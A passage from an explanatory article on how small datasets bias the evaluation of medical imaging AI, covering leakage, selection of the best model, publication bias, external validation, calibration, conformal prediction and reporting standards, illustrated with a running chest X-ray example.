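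This looks like leakage in the original study, but that study reported splitting the data by person. Nicholas and colleagues couldn't get the original code and used a newer release of the data, so they couldn't explain the difference. Their test sets held only 16 people per comparison, so 46% is indistinguishable from guessing, though it is still far below 100%.

Many papers leave out the information needed to judge whether their results are too high. About 31% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) used slices or patches of scans, and few of those that fed them to convolutional networks reported splitting the data by person.

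### Features chosen on all the data

Leakage can occur even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets. In radiomics, software computes hundreds or thousands of features from each scan, such as measures of a tumour's roundness or texture, and researchers keep the few that best predict the outcome. If they choose these features using all the patients before starting cross-validation, the test patients have already influenced the model.

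With enough features, some will correlate with the outcome by chance. In a sample of 100 patients, the best of 7,105 independent features of pure noise will typically have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the disease. Cross-validation on the same patients can't reveal that this correlation is due to chance, because it is also present in every test fold.

*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared selecting features on all the data before cross-validation, which is incorrect, with selecting them within cross-validation. It used ten public radiomics datasets of 51 to 768 patients. The incorrect method raised the best AUC on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 0.15. The AUC rose from 0.85 to 1.00 on a prostate cancer dataset with 100 cases and 7,105 features, and from 0.62 to 0.77 on a lung cancer dataset. The bias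 tended to be larger when there were fewer patients per feature.

A network that learns its features only from the training images avoids this problem. But a team makes the same mistake if it uses a frozen encoder with 2,048 features and picks the most useful ones based on all 600 X-rays. Augmentation can also cause leakage if a team makes rotated copies of its images before splitting them.

### The best of fifty attempts

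Developers usually try several networks, image sizes and ways of cleaning the data, then report the combination that scored best. Even if each test is valid, the best score is partly due to luck, so it tends to be too high.

Varoquaux demonstrated this with functional MRI scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every other session, which cancelled out any real difference between faces and places and made the expected accuracy 50%. He then analysed the scans with almost 50 standard pipelines, which combined two types of classifier with different amounts of smoothing and different numbers of points in the brain.

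With all 12 sessions, the pipelines' cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The best pipeline reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Someone who tried every pipeline on four sessions and published only the best result would report 71% accuracy on an impossible task. The 21-point error may be unusually large, since the scans all came from one person, whose attention may have drifted between sessions.

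The same effect is easy to estimate for the running example. Suppose the team trains several networks that all have a true accuracy of 85%, and reports the one with the highest score on the test set. If the networks' errors are independent, the expected winning scores are:

| Networks tried | 120 test images | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
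| 10 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 87.5% | 85.8% |

In practice, networks trained on the same X-rays tend to miss the same test images, which makes the bias smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best of ten networks would score about 88.5% on 120 images. That is still 3.5 points too high, entirely because the best network was chosen on the test set.

Choosing a model by cross-validation has the same problem if the team also reports the winner's cross-validation score. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, measured this on 32 datasets of 114 to 969 cases, splitting each in half. The study compared many combinations of features, classifiers and settings by cross-validation on one half, then tested the winner on the other.

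The winners had an average AUC of 0.75 in five-fold cross-validation but only 0.66 on the untouched half. Guessing gives 0.5, so cross-validation overstated their advantage over guessing by more than half. Repeating the cross-validation five times reduced the bias from 0.09 to 0.06. The bias was larger on smaller datasets.

Nested cross-validation, which tests models on data not used to choose their settings, gave an average AUC of 0.66 with almost no bias. Setting aside 30% of the development half as a test set gave the same result. A single final model retrained after either method was no better than one from plain cross-validation, but its reported score was about right. Averaging the predictions of the models tuned on different folds in nested cross-validation gave a slightly higher AUC on the untouched half, 0.67 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 to 0.67 for a single model from plain cross-validation.

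Demircioğlu also ran the experiment on 110 ordinary tables with few features and found almost no bias in the AUC. Those tasks were much easier, with an average AUC of 0.89. When the signal is strong, good models score clearly higher than the rest, and luck has less influence on which one is chosen. The bias is a much bigger concern for a team looking for a faint sign of disease in a few hundred scans. These experiments used traditional classifiers, but developers of deep networks have at least as many settings to choose from.

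### Which results get published

Even if every team tested a single model correctly, the published results could still be too high on average. Researchers and journals prefer results that beat chance, and a small study beats chance convincingly only if its accuracy is high.

Suppose many teams build classifiers with a true accuracy of 60%, and journals publish only those that beat guessing at the 5% level. With 30 test cases, a classifier must get at least 20 right, or 67%. About 29% of the teams will manage this, and their average published accuracy will be 71%. With 300 test cases, 55% is enough, so nearly all the teams will publish, and their average will be about 60%. Readers would see accuracy fall as test sets grow, although all the classifiers are equally good.

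Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging studies and found that larger studies generally reported lower accuracies. Studies of depression were an exception, but none of them had a large sample. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.41 between sample size and accuracy for studies of established schizophrenia. For studies of first-episode psychosis, the correlation was −0.59 after the researchers excluded one outlier. The published results were also distributed asymmetrically around their average, which is a common sign that small studies with unfavourable results are missing.

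A rival explanation is that large studies are harder. A team that needs 1,000 patients usually has to recruit them from several hospitals, with different scanners and milder or more complicated cases. Its lower accuracy could then be a correct measurement of a harder task. Varoquaux accepts that this might explain the decline, but notes that few researchers have run the same analysis on small uniform groups and large mixed ones. Abraham and colleagues pooled scans from many sites and found that this improved the prediction of autism.

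The best evidence against the rival explanation comes from *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021), which drew samples of different sizes from one large dataset, so the small samples came from the same population as the large ones. Small samples still carried a higher risk of badly wrong accuracy estimates, including very high ones, mainly because they had few test cases rather than few training cases. These errors go in both directions, so they make published results too high on average only if high scores are more likely to be published.

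Smaller studies don't always report higher accuracy. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies that used voice recordings, brain scans and other data, and found only a weak correlation (−0.22) between sample size and accuracy. The correlation was −0.38 among studies that relied on cross-validation and about zero among those with a single held-out test set.

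For brain imaging alone, the correlation was +0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with 48 studies or fewer. Leakage may have hidden any decline there. The imaging studies had a median accuracy of 97%, and Pinto Neto and Pinho warn that many MRI studies use image slices without keeping the people in training and testing separate. In the experiments by Yagis and colleagues, this kind of leakage gave accuracies above 90% whether there were 34 people or 200.

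Selective publication and more varied patients probably both contribute to the decline in reported accuracy as studies get larger, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Based on learning curves, models trained on more patients should be more accurate, not less. A very high accuracy from a few dozen patients is therefore suspect, even if readers can't find anything wrong with the study.

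### Claims to beat other models

Most papers on new methods compare the new model with older ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined how well these comparisons supported the conclusions of 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% claimed that the new method was better than older ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

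The median gap in accuracy or Dice score between the best and second-best methods was only 0.01, or one percentage point. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that the second-best method was in truth at least as good as the winner. They could do this for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers, because the others didn't report the necessary numbers. For classification, the calculation works like this:

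1. Ignore the images that both models got right or both got wrong, because these don't favour either model.
2. Count the images that only the winner got right, and those that only the runner-up got right.
3. Assume beforehand that neither model is more likely to be better.
4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is, given the two counts, that the runner-up is at least as good.

Papers almost never publish the counts for step 2, but one can calculate them from both models' accuracies and the share of images that both models got right. Christodoulou and colleagues call this share congruence. They estimated it by running five types of network on 12 other medical tasks, and applied the median, 67%, to the papers.

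This assumption affects the result. Suppose two models have accuracies of 86% and 85% on 500 images. Even if they never missed the same image, they would both be right on 71% of the images, so the overlap can't be as low as 67%. In such cases the researchers used the nearest possible value, here 71%. Only the winner is then right on 75 images, and only the runner-up on 70, so the probability that the winner isn't really better is about 34%.

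But two models would realistically miss some of the same images, since some images are hard for any model. If both are right on 83% of the images, the upper quartile in the 12 tasks, the counts are 15 and 10 and the probability is about 16%. The median assumption therefore probably exaggerates the risk for accurate models, though even 16% is about three times the usual limit of 5%.

For segmentation, the researchers compared mean Dice scores and defined congruence as the correlation between the two models' scores on the same scans. They estimated congruence from 19 methods in a public competition, and the median was again 0.67. They also had to estimate many of the standard deviations.

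| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with more than a 5% probability of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% probability | 58% | 25% |
| Test set needed to support a gain of 0.01 | At least 8 times the median of 500 images | 10 times the median of 62 images |

The first row means that for 86% of the classification papers, the published numbers leave more than a 5% chance that the new method is no better. That chance can't exceed 50% in this calculation, because the new method scored higher. This is different from 86% of the claims being false. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with higher and lower congruence, and their overall conclusion held.

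The number of test images needed for a comparison also depends on congruence. With 4,000 images, eight times the median, the probability of a false claim in the example above would fall to 12% if the models never miss the same image, and to well under 1% if both are right on 83% of the images. Researchers can avoid guessing the congruence by publishing each model's answer for every test image.

The true risk could be higher, because the calculation covers only the chance variation in which images were in the test set. It leaves out differences between training runs and the possibility that researchers tuned their own model much more than the models they compared it with.

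### Tests at another hospital

External validation can reveal several of these biases at once. Patients at another hospital won't have slices in the training set, and a pipeline that scored highest by chance will probably score lower on their images.

Few researchers with small datasets report an external validation. Piffer and colleagues found that only four of their 77 studies explicitly reported one, although 53 suggested that their model might be useful in the clinic. Among the studies that reported accuracy, the average was 90%. The datasets ranged from 16 to 299,000 samples because "small" was the researchers' own description. In the Parkinson's review, 20 of the 264 studies used an independent dataset, including 4 of the 48 on brain imaging.

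External validation was more common in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a broader review in which the median study had 460 patients. In that review, 31% of studies validated their models externally, and the reviewers could compare external and internal results for 77 models. Performance was 6% lower on external data on average. The changes ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%, and 60 models lost 10% or less. These figures may be too favourable, because researchers whose models fail elsewhere have less reason to publish the result. Pinto Neto and Pinho could make only ten such comparisons, and performance fell in eight.

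A typical loss of 6% on outside data is much smaller than the biases from leakage, so a sound internal test is often a fair guide to performance there, but an individual model can lose far more. In *Prediction of lipomatous soft tissue malignancy on MRI*, a deep network that detected cancer in fatty tumours had an AUC of 0.80 on its internal test and 0.64 on outside patients. A traditional classifier reached 0.80 on the same outside patients after the researchers corrected its features for differences between batches of scans.

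A model can score lower on external images even if its internal score wasn't inflated. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) describes a group of networks whose AUC fell from 0.95 on internal images to about 0.81 at two other sites. Five radiologists assessed the same images, and their average AUC also fell, from 0.92 to 0.75 at one site and 0.67 at the other. The outside images were evidently harder to read, which probably explains much of the networks' decline. Without the radiologists' results, a reader might have attributed all of it to overfitting.

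Scores can also rise when a model is tested on outside data. *Application and performance of deep learning models for the automated diagnosis* (Mougios, Peretzke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies on detecting a narrowed spinal canal in the neck. Only one had run such a test, and its model's sensitivity rose from 84% internally to 92% externally, while its specificity fell from 98% to 96%.

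If the team with 600 X-rays can get another 120 from a second hospital, it can use them to check its 85% accuracy. The margin of error on the difference between the two accuracies would be about ±9 points. A drop from 97% to 66%, like the one Yagis and colleagues found when they removed the leakage, would clearly show, but the team could easily miss a six-point drop. It should choose its final network before it looks at the new X-rays. If it tries ten networks on them and reports the best score, that score could again be too high because of luck.

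## Whether a single prediction can be trusted

The team in the running example has to test whether the classifier's score for an X-ray shows how far a doctor can trust that one answer. If the scores can be read as probabilities, a doctor can trust a score of 0.99 for disease more than a score of 0.6. The classifier's accuracy of 85% doesn't establish that they can be read this way.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

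If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the patients it scores at 0.9 have the disease. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. Suppose the classifier is 85% accurate and scores every X-ray either 0.99 or 0.01. A doctor who takes the scores at face value expects one mistake in 100 patients and gets 15. Testing another 10,000 X-rays would measure the accuracy very precisely, but the scores would be just as misleading.

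A calibrated model can also be useless. Half of the team's patients have the disease, so a program that scored everyone 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify which patients have it.

To check calibration, researchers usually sort the test images into groups by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In each group they compare the average score with the share of patients who have the disease. The average gap between the two across all groups is the expected calibration error. With 100 test images and evenly spread scores, each of ten groups holds about ten patients. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 10 percentage points, because ten patients rarely divide in the expected proportion. With 10,000 images the gap would be about 1 point.

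A confidence interval would help, but the bootstrap is a poor way to get one here. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies a version of the measure that squares the gaps. It shows that bootstrap intervals miss the true error too often in finite samples, especially when the model is nearly calibrated.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, used a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated outcomes as if its predictions were exactly right, then checked its calibration on 100 random samples of 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 between samples. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it before drawing a calibration curve. The team has 60 of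 each in its test set. Riley and colleagues treat the rule as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how widely the model's predictions are spread.

A team can recalibrate a network by adjusting its scores with a simple formula fitted to separate images, but the team may not be able to tell how much this helped. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found that the common estimates of calibration error depend on the size of the test set and can greatly overstate or understate the improvement.

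Calibration describes groups of patients with similar scores, so even a well-calibrated model's prediction for one patient can depend heavily on who was in the training set, as it did in the model of deaths after a heart attack. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) used simulations to show that when the training sample was small, the plausible risks for one person could cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

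Riley and colleagues also give a case where this uncertainty changes a decision. A man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted model estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the plausible versions of the model is 4.7%. They want developers to publish the uncertainty of individual predictions, though they don't think doctors should always pass it on to patients.

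### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't require the scores to be true probabilities. It replaces the single answer with a set of labels, and the set contains the correct label at a rate the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 100 images and a target of 90%, it works like this:

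1. Set aside 100 labelled images that the network never saw during training. These are the calibration set.
2. For each one, subtract the network's score for the correct label from 1. The result is high when the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 100 results and take the 91st smallest as the threshold. With *n* images, the position is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new image, do the same subtraction for every possible label and output all the labels at or below the threshold.

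Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so every label with a score of at least 0.3 goes into the set. An X-ray that scores 0.83 for disease and 0.17 for healthy gets only the label "disease". One that scores 0.6 for disease and 0.4 for healthy gets both labels, which means the classifier can't rule out either at this level.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the network is. The only assumption is that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same population. When the result for the new image's correct label is ranked with the 100 calibration results, it is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places. The set contains that label if the result is among the lowest 91, which has a probability of 91/101,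 or 90.1%.

The guarantee also holds for tiny calibration sets, but the method needs at least nine images to give a usable threshold. With fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so every prediction set has to contain every label.

### One calibration, many patients

Conformal prediction is less suited to small datasets than this suggests, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that a hospital calibrates its model once and then uses it on many patients. If the calibration images happen to be easy, the threshold is too strict and the prediction sets miss the correct label too often among all its later patients.

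Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the coverage that a single calibration achieves. If *l* is 0.1 × (*n* + 1), rounded down, its variance is:

variance = *l* × (*n* + 1 − *l*) / ((*n* + 1)² × (*n* + 2))

For 100 images, *l* is 10 and the variance is 0.00087, so the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. The same distribution gives the risk of ending up well below the target:

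| Calibration images | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | About one in a million |

Kladny and colleagues found almost the same thing with real images. They trained a network to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope pictures of the colon, then calibrated it many times on different small samples. Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations that used 10 images, but in none of those that used 200.

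Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration images for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. A thousand images is therefore a reasonable number for calibration, as it was for test sets.

A team with fewer images can be more cautious. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), who work on engineering models, propose in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* a guarantee about the one predictor a team has instead of the average over many. Under the distribution above, if the team takes the 96th smallest of its 100 results instead of the 91st, there is a 98% chance that its coverage is at least 90%. The drawback is that average coverage rises to 95%, so more patients get sets with several labels.

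The team also has to find the 100 images. They could come from the 480 training images, which may make the classifier worse, or from the 120 test images, which would leave 20, too few for a useful check. Even with all 120 test images, a measured coverage of 90% has a margin of error of ±5.4 points, so the team could easily overlook a true coverage of 85%.

Averaging results over many splits of the images makes them depend less on any one split. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) did this with 100 splits into training and calibration images, using chest X-rays of children among other data. Their measure of each prediction's reliability became more stable, but the averaged results no longer carry the exact guarantee.

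### Patients the average leaves out

Coverage can be 90% overall but much lower for some patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a network for seven skin conditions on 500 images. Overall coverage was on target, but only because coverage of ordinary moles, the most common class, was above the target. Coverage was too low for all six other classes, including melanoma, the most dangerous one to miss.

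One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each class. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026) did this for a pretrained network that graded spinal canal narrowing on MRI scans of 340 patients. They set the thresholds on half the patients and tested them on the other half, repeating the split 1,000 times. With a coverage target of 95%, a single threshold covered only 87% of the moderate cases, while separate thresholds covered about 95% of the cases in every grade.

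Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough calibration images of every class, and rare diseases don't provide them. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) used 366 retinal photographs for calibration. About 19 of them showed severe disease, if it was as common there as in the training images. When a threshold is based on 19 images, its coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

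Hasan and colleagues tested a single threshold on patients from elsewhere. One of their networks, using the simple method described above, had 90.5% coverage on test images from the original collection. Coverage fell to 65.7% on 455 photographs from another Indian eye clinic, and to 30.2% for severe disease. The camera was different and severe disease was over three times as common, so the old and new images weren't exchangeable. A variant that outputs only neighbouring grades, such as "moderate or severe", covered 71% of the severe cases, which is much better but still far from 90%, and its sets were larger.

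A change in how common a disease is can alone break the guarantee. Suppose coverage is 95% for healthy patients and 85% for diseased ones. Average coverage is then 90% at a hospital where half the patients are diseased, but 87% at a specialist clinic where 80% are.

Recalibrating on local images can restore coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a network to find tumour tissue using slides from three clinics, and its coverage fell below the target on slides from two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 image patches from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar result, with 90.2% coverage after recalibration on 1,000 images from an outside collection. Labelling 1,000 images at every new site takes a lot of work, and Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a team might do better to train on those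 images instead.

### When the sets are too large to help

Cina and colleagues met their 90% coverage target with a network that graded 95% of their normal cases correctly but only 12% of the mild and 13% of the moderate ones. It called most of the mild cases normal. The target was met because the prediction sets were large, averaging 2.4 of the four possible grades. Another conformal method reached 100% coverage at a target of 95% by listing all four grades for every image. The guarantee held in both cases, but a doctor learns little from a set that runs from normal to moderate, and nothing if it lists every grade.

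With two classes, the only informative sets are "disease" and "healthy", since a set with both labels rules nothing out. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a method can meet a guarantee of including the correct label for 90% of patients by giving 80% one correct label, 10% one wrong label and 10% both. It can also meet the guarantee by giving both labels to 90% of patients and a single wrong label to the rest.

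The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to patients who get a single label. Suppose the team's classifier gives both labels to 20 of every 100 patients. Those 20 sets always contain the correct label, so 70 of the other 80 have to be correct to reach 90%. A single label is then right only 87.5% of the time. This is slightly better than the classifier's overall accuracy of 85%, because the uncertain cases are excluded, but a doctor who reads "disease, 90% guaranteed" would be misled.

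### Bayesian networks trained on 35 and 50 patients

A Bayesian network has a distribution of plausible values for each weight, usually a bell curve, instead of the single value an ordinary network has. To analyse an image, the software runs the network repeatedly, drawing a new value for every weight each time. The prediction is more uncertain when the answers from these runs differ more.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning Approaches for Uncertainty-Aware Retinal OCT Image Segmentation*, Ball (2025) trained a Bayesian deep learning model to outline the layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans. The data came from 35 people, 21 of them with multiple sclerosis, with 49 slices each. The average Dice score was 0.927 for nine separate layers and 0.957 when some neighbouring layers were merged, as in some earlier studies. Ball notes that this contradicts the common belief that accurate training requires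 a large sample, but the test covered only about seven people from the same collection.

The evidence for the uncertainty estimates is much weaker. Ball drew 64 outlines for each slice and added up how much they varied. A threshold on this total picked out three slices with visible recording faults, which is useful. But Ball set the threshold on the same scans, including those used for training, and didn't measure whether uncertain outlines were less accurate. Ball also didn't test on scans from elsewhere.

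In an example slice, Ball attributed over 99.99% of the uncertainty to noise in the image and almost none to the network's weights. So little uncertainty about the weights is surprising for a network trained on about 28 people, and gives reason for doubt. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that Bayesian networks depend on assumptions that are often wrong or impossible to verify, so someone has to compare the networks' uncertainty estimates with their actual errors.

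Soufi and colleagues compared uncertainty with accuracy, including on independent patients, for the network that outlines muscles and bones in CT scans. They approximated a Bayesian network by leaving dropout on after training, so each of ten runs used a different random part of the network. Among the 50 patients in their own collection, more uncertain outlines tended to have lower Dice scores, with a correlation of −0.79.

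Repeating the check for one hip muscle in three outside groups gave correlations of −0.88 for 18 cancer patients, −0.88 for 20 healthy volunteers, and 0.12 for 10 patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine. The last correlation is very imprecise because it comes from only ten patients, but its interval, about −0.55 to 0.70, still excludes the −0.88 found in the other two groups. The outlines for these ten patients were good, with an average Dice score of 0.94, so the result doesn't show whether the method would have detected a bad one.

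A strong correlation lets a hospital send the most uncertain outlines to a specialist, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular outline is wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to use a Bayesian model's output as the score in conformal prediction, which adds the missing guarantee. Conformal prediction requires calibration patients whose images weren't used to train the network. If each patient counts once, a 90% target requires at least nine calibration patients, more than Ball had in the whole test set.

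## How to report a study on a small dataset

A small study can be useful if readers can see how uncertain its results are, but most medical imaging papers don't give them enough information. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but most of those didn't explain the calculation.

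Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated what the missing confidence intervals would have been. They used results from a public competition to fit a curve that predicts the standard deviation of a model's Dice scores from their mean. For the 77 papers with enough information, the typical interval was 0.03 wide, three times the typical gap between the best and second-best methods.

Readers can't rely on this method for a single paper, though. For the hippocampus segmenter with a mean Dice score of 89.7, the published curve gives a standard deviation of about 8 points, but the real one was 2.8. Only researchers who have the individual scores can report the uncertainty properly.

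Research on surgical videos has similar problems. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a list, compiled with 92 experts, of common mistakes in testing AI models for surgical video and reporting their results. The researchers then reviewed published papers and found that these mistakes were widespread. Their experiments also showed that treating video frames as unrelated can make results look more certain than they are.

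Researchers also rarely explain how they chose their sample size. *Automated brain tumor identification using magnetic resonance imaging*, a 2022 review of 234 studies, found none that reported a sample-size calculation. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier reviews covering 421 imaging studies, more than half of which left out how the sample size was chosen, how uncertain the results were, and whether the study was registered.

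### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Two checklists cover most of this research. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is the current version of a checklist specific to medical imaging. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) applies to any model that predicts a diagnosis or a later outcome.

FDA makes its own recommendations to companies that want to sell a device in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that isn't binding. The final version is on FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

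| | CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues | TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues | Draft guidance, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Size of the test set and how the team chose it | Reasons for the size of both the development data and the test data | A justification showing that the study has enough statistical power |
| Splitting | Share of images in each part, generally with no patient in more than one | How the team used its data, with the number of people and cases in each analysis | Independent test data, hidden from the developers |
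| Uncertainty | Standard deviations, confidence intervals or both | Confidence intervals, including for important subgroups | A statistical plan written in advance |
| Different settings | A test on outside data, or a reason for not doing one | Differences between the development and test data | Results by patient group, hospital and equipment |

Park (2024) points out that CLAIM requires a sample size only for the test data. TRIPOD+AI is stricter, which is useful for small studies because a dataset can be large enough to train a network but too small to test it.

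Neither checklist sets a minimum number of images, and both leave the choice of statistical method largely to the researchers. A team with 600 test images from 150 patients could report an interval that treats all 600 as independent and still technically comply. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist covers how to report a study and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model.

Metrics Reloaded, an international initiative that Reinke and colleagues describe, helps researchers choose scores that suit their task, such as the Dice score for outlines. A team still has to estimate the uncertainty of its chosen score. According to André and colleagues, the FDA requires companies seeking approval for AI devices to report confidence intervals, but researchers have not yet agreed on guidelines for calculating them in medical imaging.

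### Two ways to report the same experiment

The team with 600 X-rays might write a results paragraph like this:

> We evaluated our deep learning framework on 600 chest X-rays with an 80/20 split. It was 85.0 ± 1.3% accurate and outperformed a traditional method. These results show that it is reliable and suitable for clinical use.

The version below describes the same experiment, using the intervals already calculated for the running example. The figures for the comparison model, the repeated splits, the seeds and the learning curve are made up for illustration.

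> We used 600 chest X-rays from 600 patients at one hospital, 300 with the disease and 300 without. Before training, we randomly set aside 120 patients, 60 from each group, for one final test. We started from ImageNet weights, chose all settings by cross-validation on the other 480 patients, and fixed the threshold at 0.5 before the test. The final network classified 102 of the 120 test patients correctly (85%, 95% Wilson interval 77.5% to 90.3%). It detected 54 of the 60 patients with the disease (90%, interval 80% to 95%) and correctly classified 48 of the 60 without it (80%, interval 68% to 88%). Logistic regression on hand-made features classified 94 of the same 120 patients correctly (78%). The difference was 6.7 points (95% interval −1.6 to 14.9), so this test doesn't establish that the network is better. We also repeated the whole procedure on ten random 80/20 splits of the 480 development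 patients, choosing the settings again within each training part. Accuracy averaged 84% with all 384 training images, with a standard deviation of 4 points across splits. It averaged 80% with 192 images and 74% with 96. On one of the splits, training with ten seeds gave a standard deviation of 2 points. We did not test the network on patients from any other hospital.

The second version is longer, but almost every addition lets a reader check something.

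**Counts for each class** let readers work out results for their own patients, which they can't do from "85% accuracy on 600 X-rays". Half of the test patients have the disease. At a clinic where only 10% do, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 81% accuracy, and only one in three positive results would be correct.

Splitting by image is the same as splitting by patient here because each patient has one image. When patients have several images each, the team should report the number of patients in each part of the split and state that no patient is in more than one part, so that readers can rule out leakage.

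The team should report **how it chose its settings** and how many networks and settings it tried. If ten networks each had a true accuracy of 85%, the best would score well above that on the same 120 images by chance. Tejani and colleagues recommend calling this step "tuning" and the later steps "internal testing" and "external testing", because so many readers misunderstand "validation".

A study should report **the interval and the spread across splits** separately, because the interval describes this network and the spread describes the method that produced it. With Nadeau and Bengio's correction, the 95% interval for the method's average accuracy would be about 79% to 89%. Results from different seeds show how much of the variation comes from training alone.

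**A simple baseline** shows whether the task needs a deep network. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Here, only the network was right on 17 patients and only logistic regression was right on 9, which gives a margin of ±8.2 points on the difference in accuracy. Testing each model on a separate group of 120 patients would have given a margin of ±9.8 points.

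The last doubling of the data on the learning curve still added 4 points, so more X-rays from this hospital would probably help. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for more labels.

A sentence on whether the model was tested at other hospitals is easy to add and prevents a common misreading. None of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for detecting inflammation around dental implants, had tested its model on outside data.

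### The unexplained "±"

In the first version's "85.0 ± 1.3%", the 85.0 comes from the final test, but the 1.3 is the standard deviation across the ten splits divided by √10. This calculation wrongly treats the splits as independent, and it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the final network anyway. Readers would probably think the true accuracy is between 83.7% and 86.3%, but the correct margin is about five times as wide.

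The team could put any of these numbers after a "±":

| What the number measures | Points |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the right-or-wrong scores of single test images | 36 |
| 95% margin of error for the final network | 6.4 |
| Corrected 95% margin for the method's average accuracy | 5.4 |
| Standard deviation across ten splits | 4 |
| Standard error of the final network's accuracy | 3.3 |
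| Standard deviation across ten seeds | 2 |
| Uncorrected standard error of the average across ten splits | 1.3 |

All seven values come from one experiment, and the largest is almost 30 times the smallest. If the team doesn't explain its "±", it can make the result look more precise by reporting one of the smaller values in the table.

When scoring outlines, researchers often confuse the standard deviation of the Dice scores with the uncertainty of their mean. André and colleagues explain that only the uncertainty of the mean shrinks as a team tests more scans. The standard deviation is still worth reporting because doctors want to know how much quality varies from one patient to the next.

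CLAIM doesn't prevent this confusion, since it accepts either a standard deviation or a confidence interval. The simplest remedy is to name the quantity in words, such as "standard deviation across ten seeds", and to write intervals as ranges. A range can also show an asymmetric interval, such as Wilson's, which "±" can't.

Readers can sometimes catch the mistake. With 120 independent test images and an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so a reported "±1.3" must be something else.

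### A justification for 1,490 images

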